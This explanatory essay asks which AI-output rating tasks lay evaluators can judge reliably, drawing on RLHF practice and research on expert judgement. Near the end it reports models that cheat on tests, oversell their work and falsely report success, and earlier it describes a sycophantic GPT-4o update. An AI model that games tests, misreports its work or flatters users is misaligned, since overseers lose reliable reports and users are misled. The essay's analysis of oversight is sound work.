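# Which tasks lay evaluators can reliably supervise and which they cannot

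## What are lay evaluators asked to do for an AI system?

A lay evaluator is a person who rates an AI system's output without special training in its subject. Some lay evaluators are crowd workers, whom companies hire through online platforms. Others are ordinary chatbot users who click a thumbs-up under an answer or pick the better of two answers. A rating is any such click, score or choice. Developers use ratings to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to decide which version of a model to release. Public websites use them to rank models. One evaluator may see a poem, a tax question and a piece of computer code within an hour, and we have no reason to expect them to judge all three equally well.

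The most common task is to compare responses. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of rating interfaces, reproduces the screen that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built for its crowd workers. The screen shows two responses, and the worker chooses the more helpful one. ChatGPT gives casual users a similar choice. For InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI had people score each answer from 1 to 7 and also rank all the answers to a prompt. To compare two answers properly, an evaluator has to follow the conversation so far, read both answers in full, find the parts that correspond, weigh the differences and add them up, then record the result with a single click.

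Besides choosing preferred answers, crowd workers do safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which they try to make the model behave badly, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Training data may also include material that users send in with feedback on answers or with bug reports, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*.

### From a click to a trained model

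A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After this training it can write, but it is not especially inclined to be helpful or harmless. The most common way to change this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, people rank several outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. Second, if several people rated the same output, the developer combines their ratings, for instance by majority rule. Third, the developer uses these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score any new output would receive. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to make it more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

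The mathematics of the reward model is short. In a common version, the model gives each answer a single number, r. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is 73%, and if A leads by 3, it is 95%. Training changes the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true. An answer gets a high score because people chose answers like it, so the score reflects mistakes that many of them share as well as what they got right. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned score as an estimate of a true reward, and adds that a true reward may not exist where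 quality is a matter of taste. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, leave out the reward model and train on the choices directly, but they depend on the people choosing in the same way.

The word "feedback" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Metz and colleagues use it for anything a person communicates to a learning system, including comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. When this feedback is a judgement on an output, it is a rating. Psychologists who study judgement often use the word for information a judge receives about whether an earlier judgement was right. For example, a weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it rained. This is called outcome feedback, and none of the four steps of RLHF provides it to evaluators. After an evaluator chooses between two answers, the choice is added to the data and the next pair appears.

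### Rankings and release decisions

The best-known public ranking comes from Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. It ranks models from these votes with the same kind of formula as above, but scores each model rather than each answer. Arena, then called LMArena, told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release.

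Developers also collect their own votes before a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a candidate ChatGPT model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Staff who know the intended behaviour well also try the model by hand, and automated tests cover skills such as mathematics and coding.

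Lay evaluators are now seldom the only judges. For work that takes professional knowledge, companies hire specialists. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a firm that recruits people to train AI, had taken on 30,000 contractors in the previous year. They grade a model's attempt at, say, a financial memo or a legal brief against a detailed rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer must contain. (Paying for specialists does not in itself show that they judge better.)

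Other language models also do a growing share of the rating. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that they are used both to test models and to produce the reward for training. The known worry is that a model favours its own answers. In September 2026 Arena reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. That figure alone doesn't show whether the models or the humans are right, since a strong model's answers may be better in ways the human voters missed. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier studies could not distinguish favouritism from better answers because they mostly used subjective tasks.

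Some systems use both people and language models as judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) is a typical small example. In its blinded check, four language models and three non-expert people compared 150 pairs of answers, and the paper reports each group's majority judgment separately. Arena has trained a reward model on millions of its visitors' votes. Since July 2026, it has used this model's predictions as stand-in votes for newly released models until enough people have voted. In a test on models released after the reward model's training data ended, the resulting scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from live voting. Arena also found the reward model 8–10% more accurate than general-purpose model judges at predicting what people prefer. However, because the reward model predicts votes, even perfect predictions would miss any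 kind of error that voters overlook.

### Liking, correctness and later interests

A single click can stand for quite different judgements. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with a prescribed drug, and gets a warm, clear answer saying yes. A click rating that answer could record whether the person likes it, whether it is right about the drug interaction, or whether the person will be better off in six months for having had the conversation. The second judgement is about chemistry, and the third depends on more than chemistry.

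Lay evaluators are the authority on what they like, and no expert can overrule them on whether they enjoyed a response's tone. But this authority is limited. Coyne distinguishes ratings that count as evidence for some fact from ratings that count because the rater has the standing to decide, and argues that a lone rater has no standing to decide how a system should behave for everyone. That would take at least a representative group, and a developer who had agreed to be bound by the group's decision.

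A click may also express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or made up a preference on the spot from available cues. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether an output was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Evaluators are therefore authorities on their own taste only when they have a preference to report. Judgements of harm are a hard case, and a choice between two birthday poems may well reflect a real preference more often.

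Evaluators can be mistaken about whether an answer is correct. Arena acknowledged this in July 2026, when it added an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. The method samples contests, splits each answer into individual claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. Search agents then estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins the factual contest. By default, this result has a weight of 25% against the human votes. Across more than 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people prefer a model and how factual it is. For example, a long answer full of facts can win the vote because it looks thorough, even if it contains errors, while a refusal to answer loses despite containing none.

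The weak correlation does not prove that voters fail to notice false claims, because they may notice one and still prefer the more useful answer. But false claims were common. In ordinary text conversations, about 87% of claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, which would make the share lower.

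Users' later interests are the hardest for them to rate, because the consequences of a response have not happened yet when they click. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training, and initially assessed this as one of several changes that may together have caused the problem. The small group of users who tried the update before release liked it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and began withdrawing it three days later. The ratings may have accurately reflected what people liked, but OpenAI had taken them as a sign that the update was good for its users, which could not be determined from the ratings.

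### Measuring how good the ratings are

A reference judgement is the best available answer to check a rating against. It can be a test result, an expert panel's verdict or a later outcome. Arena, for example, counts a claim as true if verifiable information from credible internet sources supports it. Accuracy is the share of ratings that match the reference judgement. A reference judgement can be wrong, which makes the accuracy figure wrong too.

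Agreement differs from accuracy in that it measures how closely evaluators' ratings match each other. It is easy to measure because it needs no reference judgement, and researchers sometimes use it in place of accuracy. Shi and colleagues, for example, measured their 160 participants' accuracy against the choices that earlier crowd workers had made on the same pairs. This is a reasonable way to compare two screen designs, but it cannot reveal an error that both groups made. Coyne notes that there is no reason to expect much agreement among people who faithfully report different preferences, so low agreement on matters of taste need not mean careless work.

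Even accuracy can leave out what a developer most needs to know. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and lay evaluators accept or reject each one as follows.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| All answers | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The evaluators judged 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones correctly, so their accuracy is 84%. But their detection rate, the share of wrong answers they identify, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Their false approval rate, the share of wrong answers they accept as right, is 60%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would still have an accuracy of 80%, but a detection rate of zero.

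Accuracy can also change while the evaluators' skill stays the same. If the model improves until only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, and the evaluators still accept 95% of right answers and catch 40% of wrong ones, their accuracy rises to about 92%, even though they miss three of the five errors. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of the evaluators' skill when the model is better.

Adding evaluators helps with random error but not with systematic error. Random errors differ between evaluators, as when one skims a paragraph and another hits the wrong button, and they tend to cancel when a developer averages many ratings. Systematic errors are shared, perhaps because no evaluator knows the relevant fact, so averaging preserves them. If everyone misses the same 12 wrong answers in the example, using three hundred evaluators will not catch them.

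The outcome can be worse if each evaluator misses different answers, with an independent 40% chance of catching any given error. A majority vote of three then accepts over 99% of the right answers but catches only about 35% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 86%, but detection drops, and it falls towards zero as the panel grows. Although the particular misses are random, the evaluators all tend to accept answers, and the vote amplifies that tendency. Majority voting on a question of fact works when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but these voters are more likely to be wrong about the faulty answers. A developer who kept the share of votes and not just the winner would lose less information, since wrong answers would get about 60% approval and right ones about 95%.

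## Which features of a task make human judgement accurate?

Averaging preserves the errors that evaluators have in common, so a developer needs to know which tasks are likely to produce shared errors. Psychologists have studied a similar question since the mid-twentieth century, mostly by testing professionals, and for decades some admired expert judgement while others doubted it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, trace the admiring view to Adriaan de Groot, who found in the 1940s that chess grandmasters quickly spotted the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. The sceptical view goes back to Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. The formulas made more accurate forecasts in almost every case, although they used only part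 of the information that the clinicians had.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers who were sceptical of experts and those who admired them were both right about the people they had studied. The sceptics had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the admirers had mostly studied experts on subjects that stay constant, such as physics. In his theory, competence depends on knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, the mental skills to make hard decisions, good decision strategies and a suitable task. He thought researchers had paid too little attention to the task, so he listed the features that make one suitable.

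### The list of paired features

| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| the material stays the same | the material changes |
| the decision is about things | the decision is about behaviour |
| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| the problem is more predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
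| the task repeats | each task is unique |
| outcome feedback is available | outcome feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is available | only subjective analysis is available |
| the problem splits into parts | the problem does not split into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Shanteau found evidence of skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

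Grain inspection combines several features that make judgement accurate, and personnel selection lacks them. The inspector's sample does not change while it is being examined, resembles thousands of earlier samples, and can be sent to a laboratory if there is a dispute. The selector has to predict how a person will behave over several years in a job that may change, and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

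The features tend to occur together, so comparing professions can't show how much each one contributes. No single feature seems decisive. Weather forecasters, for example, are among the most accurate professionals that psychologists have tested, even though the weather's constant change should make it hard to judge.

Some features may also help one kind of judge and hinder another. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment on decomposability in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, a written list of the signs visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Residents, the least experienced group, diagnosed more accurately when they read the list before seeing the photograph. The list probably drew their attention to signs they would have overlooked. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, apparently because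 it disrupted a routine that already led them to the relevant signs. If this holds more widely, splitting a problem into parts should help beginners most.

Experts, like evaluators, can agree and still be wrong. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behaviour but whose predictions have no connection with what happens. A whole profession could share beliefs that are just as unfounded. Agreement is better evidence of accuracy when something outside the profession, such as a laboratory test, can contradict the experts.

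### A predictable environment and a chance to learn it

In their article subtitled "A Failure to Disagree", Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be predictable enough, and the judge must have had an adequate chance to learn its patterns. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and others whose intuition works, yet when they set out to map their disagreements, they found few.

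An environment is predictable in their sense if it contains valid cues, meaning signs that have a stable relationship to what the judge wants to know. A burning building probably shows signs that it is about to collapse, even if nobody has written them down. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Public information gives a stock trader no such cues, because other traders would already have acted on anything that predicted a share's price, and so moved the price.

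A predictable environment can still involve a lot of chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but some bets are reliably better than others, and players can learn which.

To learn the patterns, people need practice and quick, clear feedback on outcomes. Chess masters may need 10,000 hours of practice, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats with far less. Kahneman and Klein also point out that non-professionals have intuitive skills too, such as hearing tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone. This matters for lay evaluators because they have had a lifetime of practice at reading and talking to people.

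Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, use roulette to distinguish good outcome feedback from regularity in the task. A gambler sees where the ball lands after every spin, so the feedback is immediate, accurate and plentiful. But a balanced wheel has no pattern to learn, and a gambler who thinks otherwise is seeing a pattern in noise. A task can also be regular but give the judge no feedback to learn from. Firefighters know a great deal about burning buildings, but those who face a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding have had no chance to learn how it will behave. Waters and Gobet add that people can improve the outcome feedback a judge receives but cannot change how regular the task is.

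One professional can meet both conditions for some tasks and not for others. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both sides of Shanteau's comparison. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking the money that customers owe a company and much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. Psychotherapists, for example, can see within minutes how a patient responds to a remark, but they may never learn whether their prediction about the patient's next five years came true. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, likewise argue for analysing expertise task by task. The question of whether auditors, or crowd workers, are good judges is therefore too broad.

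### What happens without skill

A person who lacks skill at a task usually still has an opinion. One explanation is that people replace a hard question with an easier one, often without noticing, which psychologists call attribute substitution. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate from university, who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people judge how precocious she was and name a grade that is equally impressive. But early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the best guess is much closer to the average student's grade. Because most people make the same substitution, their errors point in the same direction.

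The features on the list make accurate judgement possible, but people can still get a perfectly predictable problem wrong if they don't check their answer. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. The check takes a few seconds, yet about half of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered incorrectly, as did about 90% at some less selective universities.

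Confidence is a poor guide to whether this has happened. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, whatever its quality. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat each other can therefore make people very sure. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

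### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

A judge may have years of experience and plenty of outcome feedback and still learn something false. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) attributes this to a mismatch between the setting where a person learns and the setting where that person applies the lesson. It calls a learning environment "kind" if the information in the two settings matches and "wicked" if it does not. For example, a personnel manager sees how past employees' test scores related to their work, then uses the test to choose among new applicants.

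Cases A and B are the two kind environments. In Case A the two settings match exactly, so the test that predicted performance perfectly in the past still does. In Case B they match apart from random variation, so people with higher scores tend to do better work.

The other four are wicked. In Case C, the manager's experience is incomplete. The company hired only people who scored above 10, so the manager has never seen how anyone with a lower score would have performed. The company may have been rejecting people for years who would have been good employees.

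Case D is the reverse, because the new situation includes only some of the kinds of applicants the manager learned from. The local university has lowered its admission standards, and highly qualified graduates no longer apply. The manager doesn't know this and expects the new applicants to be as good as the old ones.

In Case E the settings overlap only partly, and the cause is systematic. For example, the company gives its high-scoring recruits excellent mentors. The recruits do well partly because of the mentors, but the manager credits the test. Another example is a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He made his predictions by feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because he was carrying the disease from patient to patient on his hands. Each correct prediction made him more confident in his method.

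In Case F the two settings have nothing in common. The manager judges applicants by their physical appearance, which is unrelated to how well they would do the job.

More experience helps in Case B, because random variation evens out over many employees, but it helps much less in the wicked cases. After twenty years and a thousand recruits, the manager in Case C has still not observed the work of anyone who scored below 10. Random and systematic error in ratings differ in the same way, but here the difference arises earlier, while the judge is learning.

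Experience in a kind environment isn't misleading, but prediction there isn't necessarily easy. Hogarth and colleagues note that with enough random variation, predictions in Case B can be worse than in some wicked environments. People usually assume that their experience matches the new situation, which is simple and often good enough. To correct for a mismatch, they would have to know what was missing, and even then they may not know how large the correction should be.

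### The lens model equation

The lens model quantifies several of these ideas by treating a judgement as an estimate that a person makes from a set of cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of doctors who looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would survive. Researchers then compared these estimates with the actual number of months. Accuracy here means the correlation between judgements and outcomes, not the share of ratings that are correct. The correlation is 1 if judgements and outcomes rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

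The researcher fits two formulas to the same cues, as *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) sets out. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts what the judge will say. Each formula gives every cue a weight and adds up the results. The equation is then

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

and its four terms have the following meanings.

- Re is the predictability of the task. It is the correlation between the actual outcomes and the outcomes that the first formula predicts from the cues.
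- Rs is the consistency of the judge. It is the correlation between the judge's actual judgements and those that the second formula predicts. A judge who weighs the cues in the same way every time has an Rs near 1.
- G measures how well the judge's use of the cues matches their real importance. It is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses, such as two symptoms that are dangerous only in combination.

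The equation follows from splitting each outcome, and each judgement, into the part that its formula predicts and a remainder. The fitting method makes the remainders uncorrelated with the cues, so judgements and outcomes can correlate only through their predicted parts or through their remainders. If we scale outcomes and judgements to have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1−Re²) and √(1−Rs²). Multiplying the two standard deviations for the predicted parts by their correlation, G, gives the first term of the equation, and multiplying the two for the remainders by their correlation, C, gives the second.

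Suppose a judge uses the cues well (G = 0.9), is fairly consistent (Rs = 0.8) and notices nothing beyond the weighted sum (C = 0). On a predictable task (Re = 0.9), the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. On a less predictable task (Re = 0.4), the same judge's accuracy falls to about 0.29, with no change in knowledge or care.

| Judge, with C = 0 | Accuracy when Re = 0.9 | Accuracy when Re = 0.4 |
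|---|---|---|
| G = 0.9, Rs = 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| G = 0.9, Rs = 1 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| G = 1, Rs = 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The last row is for a judge who uses the cues perfectly. Even this judge is less accurate on the unpredictable task than the ordinary judge is on the predictable one.

The middle row corresponds to an experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from the results of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using a set of 861 patients. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and let clinician and formula compete on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied. It had learned the clinician's weights, including the wrong ones, but unlike the clinician it applied them in the same way every time. In the equation, this raises Rs to 1 and leaves G as it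 was, at the cost of whatever the clinician gained through C. (A reward model is also a copy of its judges, though usually of many people at once.)

Inconsistency is also a large part of why formulas tend to do better than people. In 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, formulas were more accurate in 63, people were more accurate in 8, and the two did equally well in 65. Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding that the people were incompetent. The formulas were often wrong too, because most of the tasks involved outcomes that were hard to predict, and using weak cues consistently gives an advantage on such tasks.

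Researchers can use the equation to find out why accuracy falls. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* reports that nurses assessed risk less accurately with physically simulated patients than with written cases. They were just as consistent with the simulated patients, but G fell, meaning that the weight they gave to the vital signs matched the signs' real importance less well. More careful or more numerous ratings from the same nurses would not have fixed this mismatch.

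Accuracy also depends on the kind of feedback a judge gets. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a meta-analysis of lens model studies from about five decades, found that the most effective kind was information about the task. For example, a judge might be told how strongly each cue is related to the outcome. Someone who receives only outcomes has to work this out from many cases, some of which will mislead by chance. Outcome feedback can still lead to accurate judgement, and where it is missing, instruction about the cues may partly substitute for it.

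### Differences between tasks and between people

Weather forecasting is well suited to comparing the effects of the task and the person, because many people forecast the same weather and soon learn whether they were right. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, analysed forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The forecasts were highly accurate, and the forecasters agreed closely. The forecasters did better than an operational forecasting model and about as well as a linear regression, a weighted sum of the kind used in the lens model.

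Accuracy also varied more between tasks than between forecasters, so the subject of a forecast was a better guide to its reliability than who had made it. The comparison covered only people who practised forecasting. Complete novices might have done worse, and including them would presumably have made the differences between people larger.

### Is the list circular?

One objection to Shanteau's list is that good judgement and the favourable features develop together, so the list does little more than identify mature fields, without explaining their success. A medieval smith, for example, judged the heat of the metal by its colour, could not measure its carbon content and often could not find out why a blade had broken. Much of this work would fall on the unfavourable side of the list. Later generations developed thermometers, chemical analysis and standard tests, and judgements about steel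 became more accurate.

Shanteau accepted the history behind this objection and thought that fields move from the unfavourable side of the list to the favourable side as they improve. The list can still predict accuracy, because a task with clear outcomes and good decision aids may be easier to judge today however it came to have them. But how the features arose matters to anyone who hopes to improve judgement by adding one. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) connects weak performance in some fields with a lack of measurable outcomes, feedback and decision aids. If these features are only by-products of success, adding them will not help much.

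The objection is stronger for some features than for others. Agreement among experts and widespread use of decision aids could easily result from a field's progress. But progress doesn't determine whether a task concerns a soil sample or a person's future behaviour, since psychiatrists will still be judging people however much psychiatry advances.

It is also circular to infer that a task is unpredictable because experts fail at it. Kahneman and Klein come close to this when they conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible, citing Philip Tetlock's long study in which highly educated specialists predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. If that study were their only evidence, the claim that experts fail at unpredictable tasks would be true by definition. They also argue separately that twentieth-century history would have been very different if the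 fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which nobody could have foreseen. But Waters and Gobet suggest another possible cause of the specialists' failure, which is that long-term political forecasters get few chances to learn from outcomes and so might miss weak patterns even if these exist.

Avoiding this circularity requires a measure of predictability that doesn't depend on how well anyone judges. The lens model provides one, Re, which researchers can calculate from cues and outcomes alone. But Re covers only the cues the researcher included, combined as a weighted sum. If someone had calculated it for infections in newborns using only the signs in the medical literature, the task would have looked less predictable than it was to the nurses. A high Re is therefore good evidence that a task is predictable, but a low Re may mean that the researcher missed useful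 cues or a better way to combine them.

Accuracy can also vary between tasks within the same profession. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters are better at routine predictions of temperature and precipitation than at predicting hail. The maturity of meteorology can't explain this difference, since both tasks rely on the same science. Hail may be harder because it is less predictable or because it is rarer and gives forecasters less practice, but both are features of the task.

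The most direct evidence comes from experiments that deliberately change a task. *The Moderating Effects of Problem Characteristics on Experts' and Novices' Judgments* compares experts and novices on a complex and moderately ill-structured problem. The experts chose fewer but more informative pieces of information, weighed the non-numerical ones more consistently and made more accurate judgements. Their advantage shrank when the researchers gave the problem more structure. The researchers had expected the gap to be widest at moderate levels of structure, which makes sense if almost anyone can solve a fully structured problem and almost nobody can solve one with no structure.

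Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments that supplied experience instead. Participants watched the outcomes of a chance process one after another, then answered probability questions that people typically get wrong. Their answers were quite accurate. Because experimenters supplied structure and informative experience directly, both appear to be causes of accurate judgement and not only signs of it. The evidence that decision aids or the expectation of some errors also improve judgement is weaker, because it rests mainly on comparisons between professions.

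## What do these features predict about lay ratings of AI output?

Nearly all the people in the research on expert judgement had practised the task they were judging. Grain inspectors had graded grain for years, and even the clinicians who were less accurate than formulas had trained for the work. A crowd worker who compares two answers about tax law usually has no such training or practice, so applying the research to lay evaluators requires some inference.

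An unfavourable task predicts poor lay ratings fairly reliably, because nobody can rate an output well, whatever their training, if nothing in it is related to whether it is right. A favourable task predicts much less, because it makes skill possible but a person still has to acquire that skill. Grain inspection has almost every good feature on Shanteau's list, yet someone who had never handled a grain sample would grade it badly.

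Larrick and Feiler report that expertise hardly transfers between fields, so skill at escaping checkmate doesn't help a person detect fraud. Lay evaluators can bring only what daily life has taught them, though that is a good deal. Experienced drivers, for example, check their blind spots and adjust to the weather without thinking about it. But this kind of skill stops improving when the practice stops getting harder, so thousands of hours in city traffic don't prepare anyone for a professional race.

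For each rating task, we should ask whether people have practised it in daily life and found out whether they were right. They have with the tone of a message, because someone who misreads a friend's irritation usually finds out. People also get plenty of practice with minor illness, but they learn the wrong lessons from it. Most colds go away whatever people take, so a useless remedy appears to work. This is a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense, since the patient never sees what would have happened without the remedy. Most people have never practised reading computer code.

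It also matters where the right answer comes from. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed studies of people making decisions with AI help. They note that people do well at simple recognition, such as whether an image includes a person or a document discusses sports. People do worse when the answer depends on social or biological processes outside human judgement. In some studies, participants who tried to detect deception, for example in hotel reviews, did little better than guessing. Most people have read hundreds of reviews, but they rarely find out which ones were fake. (The good results on recognition are partly built in, because the reference judgement in those tasks is usually other people's opinion.)

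*The moderating effects of problem characteristics* argues that the gap between lay evaluators and experts should be widest on moderately structured problems. If this holds for AI output, lay evaluators should come closest to experts on tasks that almost anyone can judge and on tasks that nobody can judge. They should fall furthest behind on tasks in between, where judging well requires knowledge they lack.

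### Whether the fault is on the screen

Evaluators who see only a model's output may miss faults that aren't visible in the text. For example, a model might summarise a forty-page contract in sentences that are all true but leave out a penalty clause. An evaluator who sees only the summary can't tell that the clause is missing, however much law they know.

Here, a fault is visible if an expert in the subject could find it from what is on the screen. This definition separates faults that evaluators miss because they lack information from those they miss because they lack knowledge. An invalid step in a mathematical proof is visible, although most people would not recognise it.

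Lay evaluators can detect software faults that appear in use, such as a button that does nothing. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly check. Such a check won't reveal whether the site encrypts passwords or stores them without protection, because both versions look the same to the user. Evaluators will also try only a few of the inputs a program must handle, so they can miss errors that other inputs would cause.

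Seeing two answers side by side can make some faults easier to notice. If the answers contradict each other, the evaluator knows at least one is wrong, though perhaps not which. But comparing two summaries won't reveal a missing penalty clause if both leave it out.

### Whether familiar cues still work

People who cannot directly check an answer look for signs of care, such as fluent sentences, specific details, correct terminology and a tidy layout. Relying on these signs is often sensible with human writers, because producing them takes effort and some knowledge, but a language model can produce them just as easily when it is wrong.

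Suppose that half of a group of human writers are careful, and that 80% of careful writers and 20% of careless ones produce polished text. A reader who sees polished text can infer an 80% chance that its writer was careful. Now suppose that a model answers half of a set of hard questions correctly, and that 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones are polished. Polish now raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 51%. A reader who still assumes 80% will trust polished answers far too much. In the lens model, the reader gives polish the same weight as before, but polish is now a weaker predictor, so G is lower.

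The cues were never perfect. Larrick and Feiler report only a modest correlation between people's claims of expertise and their later performance, so readers were already giving confident writers too much credit. They also report that physics novices attend to a problem's surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts think about the principle that solves it. Lay evaluators probably read technical answers the same way, attending to the surface features that language models are best at producing.

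People also learn from colleagues to trust a claim that the work is finished. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay published by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes models that oversell their work, stop early and say they are done, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one researcher's experience, but developers' own tests show similar behavior. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT‑5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

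Bowkis and colleagues give two more reasons why familiar cues may fail. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that people do not spot. Models also make "alien mistakes", which do not resemble human ones. For example, a model that builds a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

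Lay evaluators can reliably judge qualities of the words themselves, such as rudeness, whoever or whatever wrote them. They are less reliable when they use the words as evidence of something else, such as whether a calculation is right or whether anyone checked a source. In those cases we should expect them to be too lenient. Most model output looks careful, so an evaluator who judges correctness by how careful an answer looks will accept most answers, including wrong ones. This error is systematic because different evaluators will tend to judge correctness the same way.

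### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, following the researcher Jan Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria, so success can be verified and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so a good output is harder to specify and reasonable experts may disagree.

They also call a fuzzy task hard to supervise if human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to judge, and their example is whether an image contains a bus. Almost everyone can recognise a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly which patterns of colour make one.

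A crisp task can still be hard. A mathematical proof is about as crisp as a task can be, but most lay people could not say whether a given proof is valid. The two scales, crispness and difficulty, give four combinations.

| | Most lay people can judge it | Most lay people cannot judge it |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp** | whether a completed sudoku is right | whether a mathematical proof is valid |
| **Fuzzy** | whether a photo shows a bus | what a research paper's results imply |

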